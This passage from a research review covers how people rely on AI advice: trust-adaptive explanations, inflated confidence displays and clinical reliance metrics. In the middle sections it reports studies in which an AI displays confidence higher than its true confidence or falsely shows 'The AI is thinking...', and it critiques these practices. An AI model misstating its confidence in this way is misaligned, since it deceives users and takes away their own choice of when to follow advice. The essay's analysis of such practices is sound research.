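The gains in the first group did not meet the paper's strict threshold for significance, but the losses in the second group did. He and colleagues suggest that the tutorial may have made people who had underestimated themselves feel superior to the AI, or discouraged them from relying on it by showing its mistakes, in which case a more accurate belief made their decisions worse.

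Regression to the mean is a simpler explanation. Someone who happens to do unusually well on six questions is more likely to have underestimated their score, and will probably do less well on the next six with or without a tutorial. The reverse holds for someone who does unusually badly. Performance would therefore fall among people who had underestimated their scores and rise among those who had overestimated them, even if the tutorial did nothing. The errors in people's estimates would also shrink, because the researchers had selected people who had made such errors. When He and colleagues compared everyone who took the tutorial with everyone who didn't, they found no significant effect on accuracy, RAIR or RSR at their threshold.

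They also report that changes in self-assessment account for 59% of the improvement in accuracy among people who had overestimated themselves. But they define self-assessment as the estimated score minus the actual score, so a higher actual score automatically lowers self-assessment. The two would be correlated even if people's estimates never changed.

The experiment does not show whether correcting people's view of their own skill improves their decisions. The researchers asked about a score achieved with the AI's help, but to decide whose answer to prefer when they disagree with the AI, people need to know how often they are right without its help.

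### The case for correcting beliefs

The main argument for targeting beliefs is that a user can apply the same belief to many decisions. The user in the table who thinks a 95% accurate AI is right 65% of the time loses nothing while both kinds of mistake are equally bad. If the threshold for following the AI rose to 80%, the same belief would lead that user to overrule an AI that is right in 93% of their disagreements. A designer who had checked only the user's earlier actions would not have noticed the mistaken belief.

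Users often know the stakes better than the designer does, and the right action can depend on more than the probability of being right. *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton, 2021) compared people's predictions of re-arrest with real sentencing decisions. The judges' decisions depended on the seriousness of the crimes as well as the likelihood of re-arrest. If a risk tool's designer scored judges by how often they followed its predictions, the score would count a legitimate concern about seriousness as a failure to rely on the tool. Giving judges an accurate probability lets them decide how to weigh it against the seriousness of the crime.

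Beliefs about why an adviser fails can also affect later decisions, even when they don't change the present one. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, people who had met the never-right adviser were about equally ready to believe that it had made honest mistakes (5.7 out of 7) and that someone had instructed it to mislead them (5.9). Either belief is a reason to reject the next answer. But a person who attributes the errors to ignorance may consult the adviser again on a subject where it seems knowledgeable, which would be a mistake if it is deliberately misleading them.

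Designers can change what users believe about a model's accuracy. Mark Steyvers and colleagues, in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the added length did not make the answers more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's own confidence, people's confidence came closer to the model's true accuracy, and people got better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

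The second improvement is probably worth more than the first. Suppose a user who is right 40% of the time without the adviser lowers their confidence in each of the adviser's answers from 95% to an accurate 80%. They will still follow every answer. If they instead learn to have 95% confidence in some answers and 30% in others, they have a reason to treat the two groups differently. In the previous section's terms, only the second change can reduce discrimination loss.

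### The case for correcting actions

One reason to target actions is that advice does good or harm through what people do with it, and a better belief may never affect a decision. An experiment by Fogliato and colleagues shows how loosely beliefs and decisions can be connected. In it, 531 crowd workers read descriptions of 40 real offenders. For each offender, they estimated the likelihood of re-arrest within three years and made a yes-or-no prediction. For the last 26, they had help from a statistical tool that was about 66% accurate.

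In the sample, 42% of the offenders had been re-arrested. Participants' estimates of the likelihood of re-arrest averaged 50.4%, but they predicted re-arrest for 59.2% of offenders. They often answered "yes" after giving a likelihood well below 50%. Part of their bonus depended on how many yes-or-no predictions were right, so they would have earned more by answering "yes" only when their estimate was above 50%. Some people may have had trouble with percentages, or may have thought that missing a future re-arrest was the worse error. In either case, a researcher who knew only their stated probabilities would have wrongly predicted many of their yes-or-no answers.

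Whether people seemed influenced by the tool depended on which of their answers the researchers examined. Some participants gave a probability and a yes-or-no prediction before seeing the tool's estimate, and could then revise both. They moved their probabilities substantially towards the tool's, but rarely changed a prediction to match the one its estimate implied. They therefore appeared to rely on the tool when measured by weight of advice, but mostly to ignore it when measured by switch fraction. This may be partly because the tool gave only a probability, which left people to work out the yes-or-no answer themselves. Also, someone who revises a probability from 80% to 60% has changed their belief a lot but has no reason to change a "yes".

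A designer who improved only the probabilities might therefore see little change in the predictions. Conversely, Fogliato and colleagues cite an earlier study of uncertainty displays, by Kale and colleagues, in which people who were poor at judging probabilities still made good decisions, so correcting their probabilities would have fixed an error that wasn't harming those decisions.

Attitudes such as trust are even less direct measures of what users decide than stated probabilities are. The correlation of 0.425 between trust and following advice, quoted in the first section from the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, comes from an experiment in *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026). The 208 participants each saw an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims and chose whether to use each verdict or do more research. They used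 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones, and filled in a trust questionnaire at the end.

That positive correlation may not be reliable. The paper also reports a correlation for each of its three groups, which saw different kinds of explanation, and all three are negative (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35). Combining the groups could produce a positive correlation only if the groups with more trust also followed the AI much more often, yet Warren and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in either trust or reliance. At least one set of figures is probably wrong, perhaps because of a reversed sign.

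Even if the overall figure is accurate, it combines the use of right and wrong verdicts, so it can't show whether people who trusted the AI more made better decisions. They reported using the underlying evidence less often (a correlation of −0.29), which suggests that some of them checked less. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) finds a weaker link between trust and reliance. Of several kinds of trust, only trust in the AI's competence predicted reliance, with a standardised coefficient of 0.21, compared with 0.48 for the opinion that participants already held.

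People can rely on AI they don't trust because it is convenient. The students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* already doubted AI's reliability, yet one admitted using it more than was wise because nobody would judge the questions. The researchers argue that expressing uncertainty or citing sources would change such students' trust but not their habits. They recommend making it easier to ask a person, for example by letting students ask questions anonymously, an option that a designer who looked only at beliefs would miss. The study included only eight interviews, so this suggestion still needs testing.

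Targeting actions is also difficult because the designer must know which action was right. By design, the never-right adviser was as likely to be right as wrong on the final question, so people could not expect to score better by resisting it. A designer who rewarded them for overruling it would have been right given what they knew, but could not have relied on their scores to show this.

A company may also lack the data for either approach. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that conversation records show what users say next, but largely leave out what they privately believe and what they later decide. To tell whether people misjudged the adviser or acted against their own judgment, a researcher has to ask them, just before the final decision, how likely the AI's answer is to be right and how likely their own is. More information about the adviser's accuracy is unlikely to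 help someone who gives it a 20% chance of being right and follows it anyway, but it might help someone who puts the chance at 80% despite four errors in a row.

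## Assistants that change what they show in order to improve reliance

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) built an assistant that responds to how much its users trust it. Users rated their trust after every case, and the latest rating determined whether the assistant argued for its next recommendation, argued against it or made the user wait. The goal was to improve how people used the advice, not to correct their trust ratings, which served only as a warning that people were likely to misuse the advice.

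### Trust ratings and the next decision

Each participant worked through 30 problems in a sequential design, with the AI's confidence shown beside its answer. After each final decision, they learned the correct answer and rated from 0 to 10 how much they trusted the AI to help them with the task. Lay people with at least an undergraduate degree answered school science questions that the researchers had reduced to two options. Doctors diagnosed synthetic patients from lists of symptoms, choosing among four conditions. Without help, the lay people were right 67% of the time and the doctors 74%.

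The researchers simulated the AI by drawing a confidence between 50% and 95% for each problem, then making the answer right with that probability. This calibrated AI was right on 71% of the problems. For the science questions they also made an overconfident version, which was right on 64%. Each condition had 30 lay people or 20 doctors.

In a first study, the assistant behaved the same way throughout. The researchers grouped the disagreement cases by the user's latest trust rating and calculated the switch fraction for each rating. Trust ratings and switch fractions had a correlation of 0.80 to 0.95, depending on the task and the AI. In the disagreement cases, over-reliance rose with trust (correlations of 0.50 to 0.78) and under-reliance fell (−0.74 to −0.90). Doctors accepted 26% of the assistant's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of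 its right diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

These correlations describe at most eleven averages, one for each rating. Averaging removes most of the variation between people and between cases, so trust must predict a single decision much less well than 0.95 suggests. The study also can't show that trust caused the switching, since people who are bad at a task have reason both to trust the AI and to switch. People who trust the AI more accept more advice of both kinds, which is a familiar pattern.

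### Arguing for the advice, or against it

In the main experiments, the assistant added three or four sentences supporting its answer when the user's trust was 4 or lower. When trust was 9 or 10, it added one or two reasons why its answer might be wrong. GPT-4o had written both kinds of text in advance for every option, so users with low trust sometimes read a persuasive case for a wrong answer.

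The table compares people who received these texts with people who saw only the answer and its confidence. It covers only disagreement cases at the relevant level of trust, and its ranges span the two science settings and the diagnosis task. The researchers call the sum of over-reliance and under-reliance "total inappropriate reliance."

| Text added | Trust rating | Targeted error | Total inappropriate reliance | Accuracy |
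|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting explanation | 0 to 4 | Under-reliance fell by 13–31% | Fell by 9–38% | Rose by 10–19% |
| Counter-explanation | 9 or 10 | Over-reliance fell by 10–23% | Fell by 19–36% | Rose by 8–20% |

The largest falls in the total are bigger than the largest falls in the targeted error, so the other error must also have fallen in at least one setting for each kind of text. A change in people's willingness to switch would not alone lower both errors, so some people apparently got better at telling right advice from wrong.

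When the researchers used both kinds of text in the same session, with the calibrated AI, total inappropriate reliance was lower and accuracy was higher than with either kind alone. They then repeated the science task with a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, and 30 people in each of two groups. The model answered each question ten times, and the researchers used the share of answers that agreed as its confidence. The explanations came from the model's own reasoning for either option.

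| Trust rating | Measure | No added text | Text adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Under-reliance | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| 9 or 10 | Over-reliance | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Either | Total inappropriate reliance | 83.5% | 68.2% |
| Either | Accuracy | 58.4% | 67.8% |

When trust was 9 or 10, making people wait ten seconds after seeing the advice also reduced total inappropriate reliance and raised accuracy, although the wait gave them no new information. The assistant made people wait 15 seconds whenever it showed a supporting explanation, so part of the explanations' benefit may have come from the wait. The researchers did not test a wait without an explanation at low trust.

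### What did not work

Showing explanations every time helped less than showing them selectively, and sometimes did harm. Supporting explanations on every case lowered the doctors' accuracy. On the science questions with the calibrated AI, constant supporting explanations increased under-reliance at low trust, the error they were supposed to prevent. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people stopped believing the explanations after seeing so many persuasive arguments for wrong answers. Constant counter-explanations also helped less than selective ones, and with the overconfident AI, high-trust users did worse with them than with no explanation.

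When trust was low, the researchers also had the assistant display "The AI is thinking..." for ten seconds before answering, although it did no extra reasoning. They hoped people would take the advice more seriously, but neither total inappropriate reliance nor accuracy improved much.

The most serious practical obstacle is that a product may have no measure of its users' trust. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of inferring it from the record of each session, such as the AI's accuracy on the last five problems. For new users, the estimates correlated with the reported ratings at only 0.25 to 0.51. They also scored how well each method detected moments of low and high trust, using F1, which combines the share of flagged moments that are genuine with the share of genuine moments that the method flags. No method scored above 0.50. A method with that score might miss half of the low-trust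 moments and be wrong about half of those it flags. An assistant that relied on such a method would often explain itself at the wrong time, which was also much of the problem with explaining itself every time.

Asking users directly how much they trust the AI is more reliable and did not seem to disturb their decisions. Accuracy on disagreements was 61.9% among people who rated their trust and 60.2% among those who did not. But the experiments gave everyone the correct answer after each case, so their ratings could follow the AI's performance, whereas in most workplaces that feedback arrives late or never.

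### Comparing people at moments of low trust

The first table compares low-trust moments in one group with those in another. Although the researchers randomly assigned people to groups, they did not randomly assign which moments were low-trust. An explanation can change a user's next trust rating, and therefore which users and cases count as low-trust later in the session.

Suppose each group contains ten stubborn users, who reject 80% of correct advice when their trust is low, and ten flexible users, who reject 40%. Without explanations, each person has six low-trust cases in which the AI disagrees with them and is right, so under-reliance is 60%. With explanations, nobody's decisions change, but the flexible users like the explanations and raise their ratings above 4 after two such cases. The stubborn users still contribute 60 low-trust cases, but the flexible users now contribute only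 20. Under-reliance at low trust rises to 70%, so the explanations look harmful. If the stubborn users had raised their ratings instead, the figure would be 50% and the explanations would look helpful.

Statisticians call this conditioning on a post-treatment variable. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) illustrates it with a treatment that saves weak patients. The treated survivors include more weak people than the untreated survivors, so comparing the two groups is unfair even in a randomised trial. *Post-treatment problems* (2025) describes the same problem in a trial of community policing, where an analyst might want to look only at the places that carried out the programme properly.

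Two comparisons would avoid the problem. One uses only the first time each person's trust falls to 4 or below, because until then the adaptive assistant has behaved exactly like the ordinary one, but this gives at most one case per person. The other uses every case, whatever the person's trust. Srinivasan and Thomason report improvements across all disagreements in nearly every setting, though the improvements were smaller for counter-explanations. But they tested significance only at the moments of extreme trust, reasoning that the assistant behaved identically the rest of the time.

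The evidence from those moments came from few people. When the researchers averaged by person and left out anyone with fewer than three relevant cases, most conditions had fewer than ten people for either error rate and fewer than five for the total. The results pointed in a similar direction, but a few unusual users could account for much of any difference.

A better experiment would randomise whether the assistant explains itself each time a user's trust falls to 4 or below. This would be a micro-randomised trial, which *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (2021) describes as one where researchers decide by chance at each decision point whether to intervene. The cases with and without an explanation would then have comparable histories, and each user could contribute many cases.

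### Adding two error rates

With two possible answers, the researchers' objective is a simple function of the scores from the hotel-review experiment:

Total inappropriate reliance = (1 − RAIR) + (1 − RSR) = 2 − RAIR − RSR

This total is therefore 1 minus the index RAIR + RSR − 1, so lower is better, and a person who adopts correct and incorrect advice at the same rate scores 1. The equation holds only approximately in the diagnosis task, because over-reliance there includes switching from one wrong diagnosis to another.

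The total of the two error rates is a better target than either rate alone because it rewards discrimination. But it weights them equally, while accuracy after disagreement weights under-reliance by q and over-reliance by 1 − q.

Suppose an intervention lowers over-reliance by 15 points and raises under-reliance by 5. Total inappropriate reliance falls by 10 points whatever q is. If q is 50%, the intervention prevents 5 errors in every 100 disagreements. If q is 75%, it has no effect on accuracy, and if q is 90%, it causes 3 extra errors.

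Srinivasan and Thomason's science questions were a favourable case for their objective. The published rates for the calibrated AI imply that q was about 56%, so opportunities for the two errors were almost equally common and the total moved with accuracy. With a more accurate AI, the total and accuracy can move in opposite directions. The table shows what happens to the loan officer, who faces a q of 65%, when only the threshold for switching changes.

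| Officer's threshold | RAIR | RSR | Total inappropriate reliance | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 78% |
| Neutral | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 79.5% |
| Most accurate | 0.89 | 0.29 | 0.82 | 81% |

Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, total inappropriate reliance is always lowest at the neutral threshold. Berger and colleagues show that this threshold gives the highest accuracy only when the person and the AI are equally accurate. An assistant that learned to minimise total inappropriate reliance would push every user towards the neutral threshold, including users who would do better to accept nearly all of its advice.

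Srinivasan and Thomason recognise that the two errors may not be equally bad. They give the example of a company that sells an assistant to doctors and worries more about over-reliance because it could be liable. They suggest a utility function that weights the errors. A designer who uses one should include q as well as how harmful each error is, since a rare error can matter less than a common one even if it is more harmful.

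Like RAIR and RSR, the objective leaves out cases where the user initially agrees with the AI, and so does the accuracy figure that the researchers report beside it. But counter-explanations can appear in these cases. If one leads a doctor to abandon a correct diagnosis, or to notice a mistake that the AI also made, neither measure will change.

*Should I stay or should I show?* (Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) avoids these difficulties by aiming to reduce errors in people's final decisions instead of optimizing a reliance score. Its system estimates, for each case, how likely people are to make a mistake with and without some extra information, such as a model's prediction. If people would be wrong 40% of the time without it and 25% with it, showing it would lower their error rate by 15 percentage points. If it would raise their error rate from 10% to 18%, the system hides it. When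 the system can show the information only a limited number of times, it picks the cases with the largest expected gain. Each case counts according to its effect on the final decision, and a designer can replace the error rate with a measure of harm.

The method requires data from different people who judged the same cases with and without the information, and if its estimates are bad, it can do worse than never showing anything. In two user studies, people did better on one task when the system chose what to show than when they chose for themselves, and about equally well on the other. The researchers suggest that people may follow advice less readily when they haven't asked for it. That would be a problem for any assistant that decides when to offer advice, including one that responds to users' trust.

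### Displaying more confidence than the AI deserves

The adaptive assistant chose which reasons to show but did not change its confidence figure. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) had earlier changed the figure itself in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, to test whether an AI that overstated its confidence could lead people to better decisions.

The researchers first studied how people respond to advice. Participants judged the period of a painting, the city in a photograph, whether an online comment was sarcastic, or a person's income from census data. Each task had 32 questions, each with two possible answers. Participants answered by moving a pointer along a scale between the two, with the middle meaning "unsure". They then saw the AI's answer as a marker on the same scale and could move their pointer. They read that the advice was about 80% accurate, but never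 learned whether any answer was right. The "AI" advice was the average answer of earlier participants, which was roughly calibrated.

People moved their pointer only about half the time, so the researchers modelled their behaviour in two stages, with a small neural network for each. One predicted whether a person would move the pointer at all, and the other predicted how far. Both used the person's first answer, the AI's confidence, whether the person and the AI agreed, and facts such as the person's age and education.

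The researchers then looked for the way of displaying confidence that would produce the best final answers from these simulated people. If A is the log-odds of the AI's true confidence in its answer, the display shows:

Displayed confidence = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(αA + β))

With α = 1 and β = 0, the display shows the AI's actual confidence. Increasing β raises the lowest confidence the AI can show, and increasing α makes the displayed confidence climb faster. With both set to 1, for example, an actual confidence of 60% appears as 80%, and 90% appears as 96%. The formula never changes which answer the AI recommends. The best values for the simulated people made the displayed confidence much higher than the actual confidence.

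Finally, the researchers recruited 50 new people in the United States for each task and gave each person either the honest or the altered display. Accuracy rose more with the altered display on nearly all the tasks. The researchers repeated the two image tasks with 50 people each in the United Kingdom, where the altered display added 8.5 points on the paintings and 1.7 on the cities. Across both countries, the gain in accuracy was statistically significant (p = 0.009).

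### Why the altered figures helped

The AI was better than the participants at every task, and the gains in the United States were largest where its lead was largest. The last column below gives estimates of q based on the published accuracies, assuming independent errors. The advice came from other people's answers, so the participants and the "AI" probably made some of the same mistakes, which would make the true values of q higher than these estimates.

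| Task | People alone | AI alone | AI right in disagreements (q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 63.7% | 90.1% | 84% |
| Cities | 70.7% | 87.5% | 74% |
| Census incomes | 70.1% | 78.1% | 60% |
| Sarcasm | 72.7% | 78.1% | 57% |

On the paintings, almost any reason to stop overruling the AI would have been enough for people. A further experiment with 100 people supports this reading. One group saw the AI's marker at the same point near the end of the scale on every painting, so they couldn't use it to tell which answers were more reliable. After the researchers adjusted for people's first answers, accuracy rose by 29.1 points in this group, 28.5 with the altered confidence and 19.0 with the unaltered confidence. The groups had only about 25 people each, so the small differences mean little, but the fixed marker did at least as well as the altered confidence, which the researchers had optimised.

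People who saw the altered confidence in that experiment were 82.7% accurate, below the 90% they would have scored by copying the AI. Telling them the AI's true accuracy might have helped them as much. If they read that the advice was about 80% accurate, as in the first study, that figure was ten points too low for the paintings. On Lai and Tan's hotel reviews, telling people the classifier's true accuracy apparently raised their own accuracy by nearly 13 points. Vodrahalli and his co-authors did not compare such a statement with the altered display. They called their work an initial exploration, accepted that the method can mislead users and said it is not ready for practical use.

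### Later tests

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, found the opposite effect. Participants matched photographs to one of three cities, with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The AI's displayed confidence averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, with 42 people in each group. The overconfident (80%) display raised the rate at which people followed wrong advice from 28% to 41% and cut their gain in accuracy from 11.9 points to 7.2. The underconfident (60%) display cut the gain to 6.5 points.

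Base rates probably explain much of the conflict. Unaided people were right on 65% of these photographs, so when either the person or the AI was right, but not both, it was the AI only about 56% of the time. Making people follow the AI more often could not help much, and anything that impaired their judgement would make them less accurate.

Only 26% of the people with the overconfident AI noticed that it was overconfident. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told people about the overconfidence and gave them feedback on ten practice cases. Most people recognised it and followed wrong advice less often, but they also rejected right advice more often, and their accuracy gain of 8.0 points was no better than before. People who had learned that the confidence figures were wrong also came to doubt the AI's answers, although these were as accurate as before.

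*Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) shows that users can correct for a distorted display if they find out whether the AI was right. In the experiment, 200 people judged from the AI's confidence alone whether each of its answers was correct, and got feedback every time. With an overconfident AI, their accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten, about the same as with a well-calibrated one. Participants could not use their own knowledge, and confidence separated right answers from wrong ones unusually well, so learning would probably be slower elsewhere. Even so, an inflated confidence figure is likely to lose its effect where users get regular feedback, and to keep it longest where they cannot discover that the figure is false.

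Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, also altered the probabilities shown, but to correct for how people perceive them. According to prospect theory, a theory of decisions under risk, people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. If people react to "90%" as though it meant 80%, showing "90%" gives them the right impression of a true 80%. The researchers applied this correction to forecasts of rain and of loan repayment, with 30 and 35 people for each version of the display. Decisions followed the corrected forecasts more closely than ordinary calibrated ones, but stated trust hardly differed.

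The researchers did not show that decisions improved. They measured the correlation between forecasts and decisions, which can rise just because the displayed numbers are spread further apart. Their idea complicates the choice between correcting beliefs and correcting actions, because an inaccurate figure is supposed to produce a more accurate belief. This can work only for people who distort probabilities in the expected way. The correction was based on an average for American respondents, and a user who takes "90%" literally ends up misinformed.

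### Accurate figures that are more useful

Honest confidence can fail to help even when people perceive the numbers correctly. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) notes that ordinary calibration is not enough when the user knows something the AI doesn't. For example, when an AI reports 80% confidence, it may be right 80% of the time overall, but only 60% of the time when an experienced user is confident that it is wrong. That user needs the 60% figure, which is a version of q.

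In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) tested AI estimates adjusted for people's confidence in their own guesses. Players in an online game saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the colour of a card drawn from the whole pile, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. For one group, the researchers adjusted the estimates to be accurate separately at different levels of player confidence. The adjustment led players to choose the better colour about 2 percentage points more often. The evidence for this improvement was strong for players whose first guess was already the better one and weak for the rest.

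That is a smaller gain than Vodrahalli and his co-authors found in their best task, though the tasks are too different to compare directly. The adjustment also requires data on users' confidence. But the figures remain true, and a user who learns how the system produced them has no reason to stop believing them.

### What a designer gives up either way

A designer who refuses to alter confidence figures may lose some accuracy. The British participants gained about 5 points on average, and people who undervalue a much better AI could gain more. In a screening programme, that could mean more patients get the right diagnosis. A truthful statement of the AI's accuracy, or of q, might achieve much of the same gain, so a designer should test one first.

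If a designer lets an assistant show altered confidence figures, users can no longer decide for themselves how high the AI's confidence must be before they follow it. *Persuasive Calibration* (2025) points out that people lose little by taking calibrated predictions at face value, whatever they have at stake. A display tuned to maximise average accuracy suits only users for whom following wrong advice and overruling right advice are equally bad. It does not suit the user from the previous section, who should follow the AI only when it is at least 70% likely to be right. If the display shows 80% when the true probability is 60%, this user will follow the AI, with an expected harm of 2.8, when overruling it would have had an expected harm of 1.8. The average accuracy of all users could rise at the same time.

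*Persuasive Calibration* also studies how far a designer with separate interests could distort predictions before users stop trusting them. Li and colleagues ask whether regulators should permit even well-meant adjustments, since a company with something to sell could use the same technique against its users. A score such as accuracy after disagreement would not distinguish well-meant adjustments from self-interested ones, because it measures only what people did.

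One way to judge whether an intervention is acceptable is to ask whether it would still work if users knew about it. Srinivasan and Thomason recommend telling users that the assistant is tracking their trust, and a pause or a counter-argument could plausibly still work after that disclosure. A false message that the AI is thinking could not work if users knew it was false, and neither could a displayed confidence of 80% if users knew that the designer believed the correct figure was 60%.

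## Clinical decision support when the correct answer is uncertain

Srinivasan and Thomason could tell participants the correct answer after every case because they had built the cases themselves. When a doctor accepts or rejects an AI's advice, the hospital may wait months for a biopsy or the patient's later history to show who was right, and sometimes it never finds out. Nobody can calculate accuracy, RAIR or RSR without a correct answer, and using a wrong one can make the scores badly misleading.

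### Clinicians and simulated second opinions

*Calibrating Reliance*, an AAAI-26 conference paper by Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, combines six experiments involving more than 300 clinicians. All six used a sequential design, and in five, clinicians also rated their confidence before and after seeing the advice. The AI was usually a simulation with a fixed accuracy.

| Task | Clinicians | Cases | AI's accuracy | Switch fraction | "Appropriate reliance" score |
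|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee lesions on MRI | 12 | 120 | 80% | 13% | 27% |
| Spinal fractures on X-ray | 7 | 12 | 78% | 44% | 39% |
| Heart rhythms on ECG | 21 | 20 | 70% | 32% | 17% |
| Bleeding risk in endoscopy videos | 274 across the three endoscopy tasks | 30 | 80% | 30% | 30% |
| Inflammation in endoscopy videos | | 30 | 80% | 26% | 26% |
| Severity of ulcerative colitis | | 30 | 80% | 27% | 35% |
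| Pooled estimate | | | | 28% | 28% |

Clinicians' accuracy rose by an average of 3.5 percentage points after they received the advice (the paper's abstract gives 2). Even in the spinal X-ray and colitis experiments, where the AI was less accurate than the average clinician, clinicians with advice were more accurate on average than either clinicians or the AI alone.

Cabitza and colleagues conclude that "disuse" (rejecting right advice) was a bigger problem than "misuse" (adopting wrong advice). They measure both with the odds ratios from the dominance view. In their pooled results, the odds of keeping a wrong answer despite right advice were 1.75 to 2 times the odds of accepting the correction (the paper's text and table differ slightly). The odds of giving up a right answer for wrong advice were about a fifth of the odds of keeping it. These ratios imply an RAIR of roughly 0.35 and an RSR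 of a little over 0.8, close to the 34% and 80% that Berger and colleagues found across ten datasets. Clinicians were reluctant to switch, but they adopted right advice about twice as often as wrong advice.

### A score that depends on confidence

The "appropriate reliance" score in the last column tries to cover every case, including those where the clinician and the AI agree from the start. Campagner and colleagues, who set out its formal definition, divide the number of these outcomes by the number of all cases:

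- The clinician gives up a wrong answer for the AI's right one.
- The clinician keeps a right answer despite wrong advice.
- The clinician and the AI are both wrong at first, but the clinician ends up right.
- Both are right, the clinician keeps the answer, and their confidence rises.
- Both are wrong, the clinician keeps the answer, and their confidence falls.

The last two include cases that RAIR and RSR leave out, on the reasoning that advice can influence people without changing their answer. A score of 1 requires RAIR and RSR to both be 1, but the reverse doesn't hold, because someone can handle every disagreement perfectly without becoming more confident when the AI agrees.

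This makes the score hard to interpret. The radiologists in the MRI experiment were right on 79% of scans unaided. If their errors were independent of the AI's, they would initially disagree with it on about 33% of scans. A radiologist who resolved every disagreement correctly, and whose confidence never changed, would score only 33%, which Cabitza and colleagues would grade as "fair". A radiologist who is already fully confident in a right answer can't become more confident, so they get no credit when the AI agrees.

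The loan officer from the first section initially agreed with the AI on 66 applications and made 20 appropriate decisions in the cases where they initially disagreed. The officer's score could be anywhere from 20% to 86%, or from "poor" to "excellent" on the same scale, depending only on how the officer's confidence changed in those 66 applications.

The two papers also give very different scores for the ECG experiment, 17% ("insufficient") in one and 52% ("very good") in the other. Missing confidence ratings may explain the gap. About 69% of the ECG cases began with the person and the AI in agreement, and counting half of those as appropriate would raise 17% to about 52%. Campagner and colleagues make a similar assumption when they calculate the score expected by chance, treating confidence as equally likely to rise or fall.

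That assumption affects another of their measures, which they call appropriate influence:

Appropriate influence = 1 − (1 − appropriate reliance) ÷ (1 − appropriate reliance expected by chance)

A value above 0 means that people did better than chance. The MRI experiment scored −0.59 because its appropriate reliance was about half the level the formula gives for chance. But the chance model assumes that confidence always changes, and on a short rating scale it often stays the same. A negative value therefore doesn't prove that the radiologists used the advice worse than someone choosing at random.

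The odds ratios for the two biases are no more precise than RAIR and RSR when one of the counts is small, although Campagner and colleagues also argue that they can be more precise because they use all the cases. The variance of the logarithm of an odds ratio is approximately the sum of the reciprocals of its counts. The loan officer switched to wrong advice 3 times and resisted it 9 times, and these two counts contribute 1/3 + 1/9 = 0.44. The other applications add 1/97 + 1/91, which raises the variance to 0.47.

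Cabitza and colleagues list four steps for putting their score into practice. Developers should build it into their design process, alongside the two bias measures. Researchers should test in live clinics whether it predicts accuracy, consistency and confidence. Hospitals should train clinicians to recognise when to take advice, and regulators should accept reliance as a criterion for approving such systems. The live tests will be harder to run than the simulations because a live case may have no known answer, whereas the researchers chose past cases with recorded answers for the simulations.

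### A record of the wrong thing

Even an accurately recorded outcome may be only a proxy for what the clinician cares about. Guerdan, Holstein and Wu (2022), in *Under-reliance or misalignment?*, argue that an AI learns to predict a recorded outcome, while the professional using it judges something broader.

Their medical example is cardiovascular disease. A physician weighs many factors to judge a patient's overall risk, but a model may learn only from recorded heart attacks. Suppose the model rates a patient as low risk and the physician disagrees because of signs that aren't among the model's inputs. The patient later has a stroke but no heart attack. The model's advice is then scored as correct, so the case counts as under-reliance and lowers the physician's RAIR, even though the physician was right about the danger.

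Treatment can also make a wrong prediction look right. If the model predicts low risk but the physician prescribes a drug that prevents a heart attack, the model again appears correct in the record. The better the treatment works, the more the physician's decision looks like a mistake. A model trained on such records will underestimate the risk for the patients whom treatment helped most.

A third problem is that some decisions prevent anyone from learning the outcome. If the loan officer rejects an applicant who the AI predicted would repay, the bank never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid. It can check the officer's judgement only when the officer approves a loan that the AI advised against, so an RAIR or RSR calculated from the bank's records would cover only those disagreements.

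Guerdan and colleagues make a conceptual argument and don't estimate how often justified overrides count as errors, but they cite a real example of the mismatch. A child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, predicts whether a child will enter foster care within two years. Social workers have reported overriding it partly because they have to judge whether the child is safe now. A manager who treated all those overrides as under-reliance might press staff to follow a prediction about foster care when they need to judge the child's current safety.

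The argument could also excuse any override, since a professional can always claim to have had something broader in mind. Researchers can test the claim by looking at outcomes the tool was not built to predict. If patients whom physicians rated high risk against the model's advice later have more strokes and hospital admissions than similar patients, the physicians probably saw something that the heart-attack record does not show. Treatment can obscure this comparison too.

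### How random recording errors distort RSR

Suppose the record measures the right thing, but a random 10% of its answers are wrong. A clinician and an AI disagree about 1,000 cases, each with two possible answers. The AI is right in 900 cases and the clinician in the other 100. After seeing the advice, the clinician always chooses correctly, so their true RAIR and RSR are both 1.

| | Record says the AI was right | Record says the clinician was right | Total |
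|---|---|---|---|
| AI was right, and the clinician switched | 810 | 90 | 900 |
| Clinician was right, and kept their answer | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Total | 820 | 180 | 1,000 |

Measured RAIR is 810 ÷ 820, or about 0.99, which is nearly correct, but measured RSR is 90 ÷ 180, or only 0.50. The same error rate affects both columns, but the AI was right in 900 cases, so a 10% error rate wrongly records 90 of them as AI mistakes. That is as many as the correctly recorded cases where the clinician was right, so half of the AI's apparent mistakes are errors in the record. A hospital that trusted the RSR would conclude that a perfect clinician follows half of the AI's wrong advice.

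If e is the error rate of the record, a perfect clinician's measured RSR is:

Measured RSR = (1 − q)(1 − e) ÷ [(1 − q)(1 − e) + qe]

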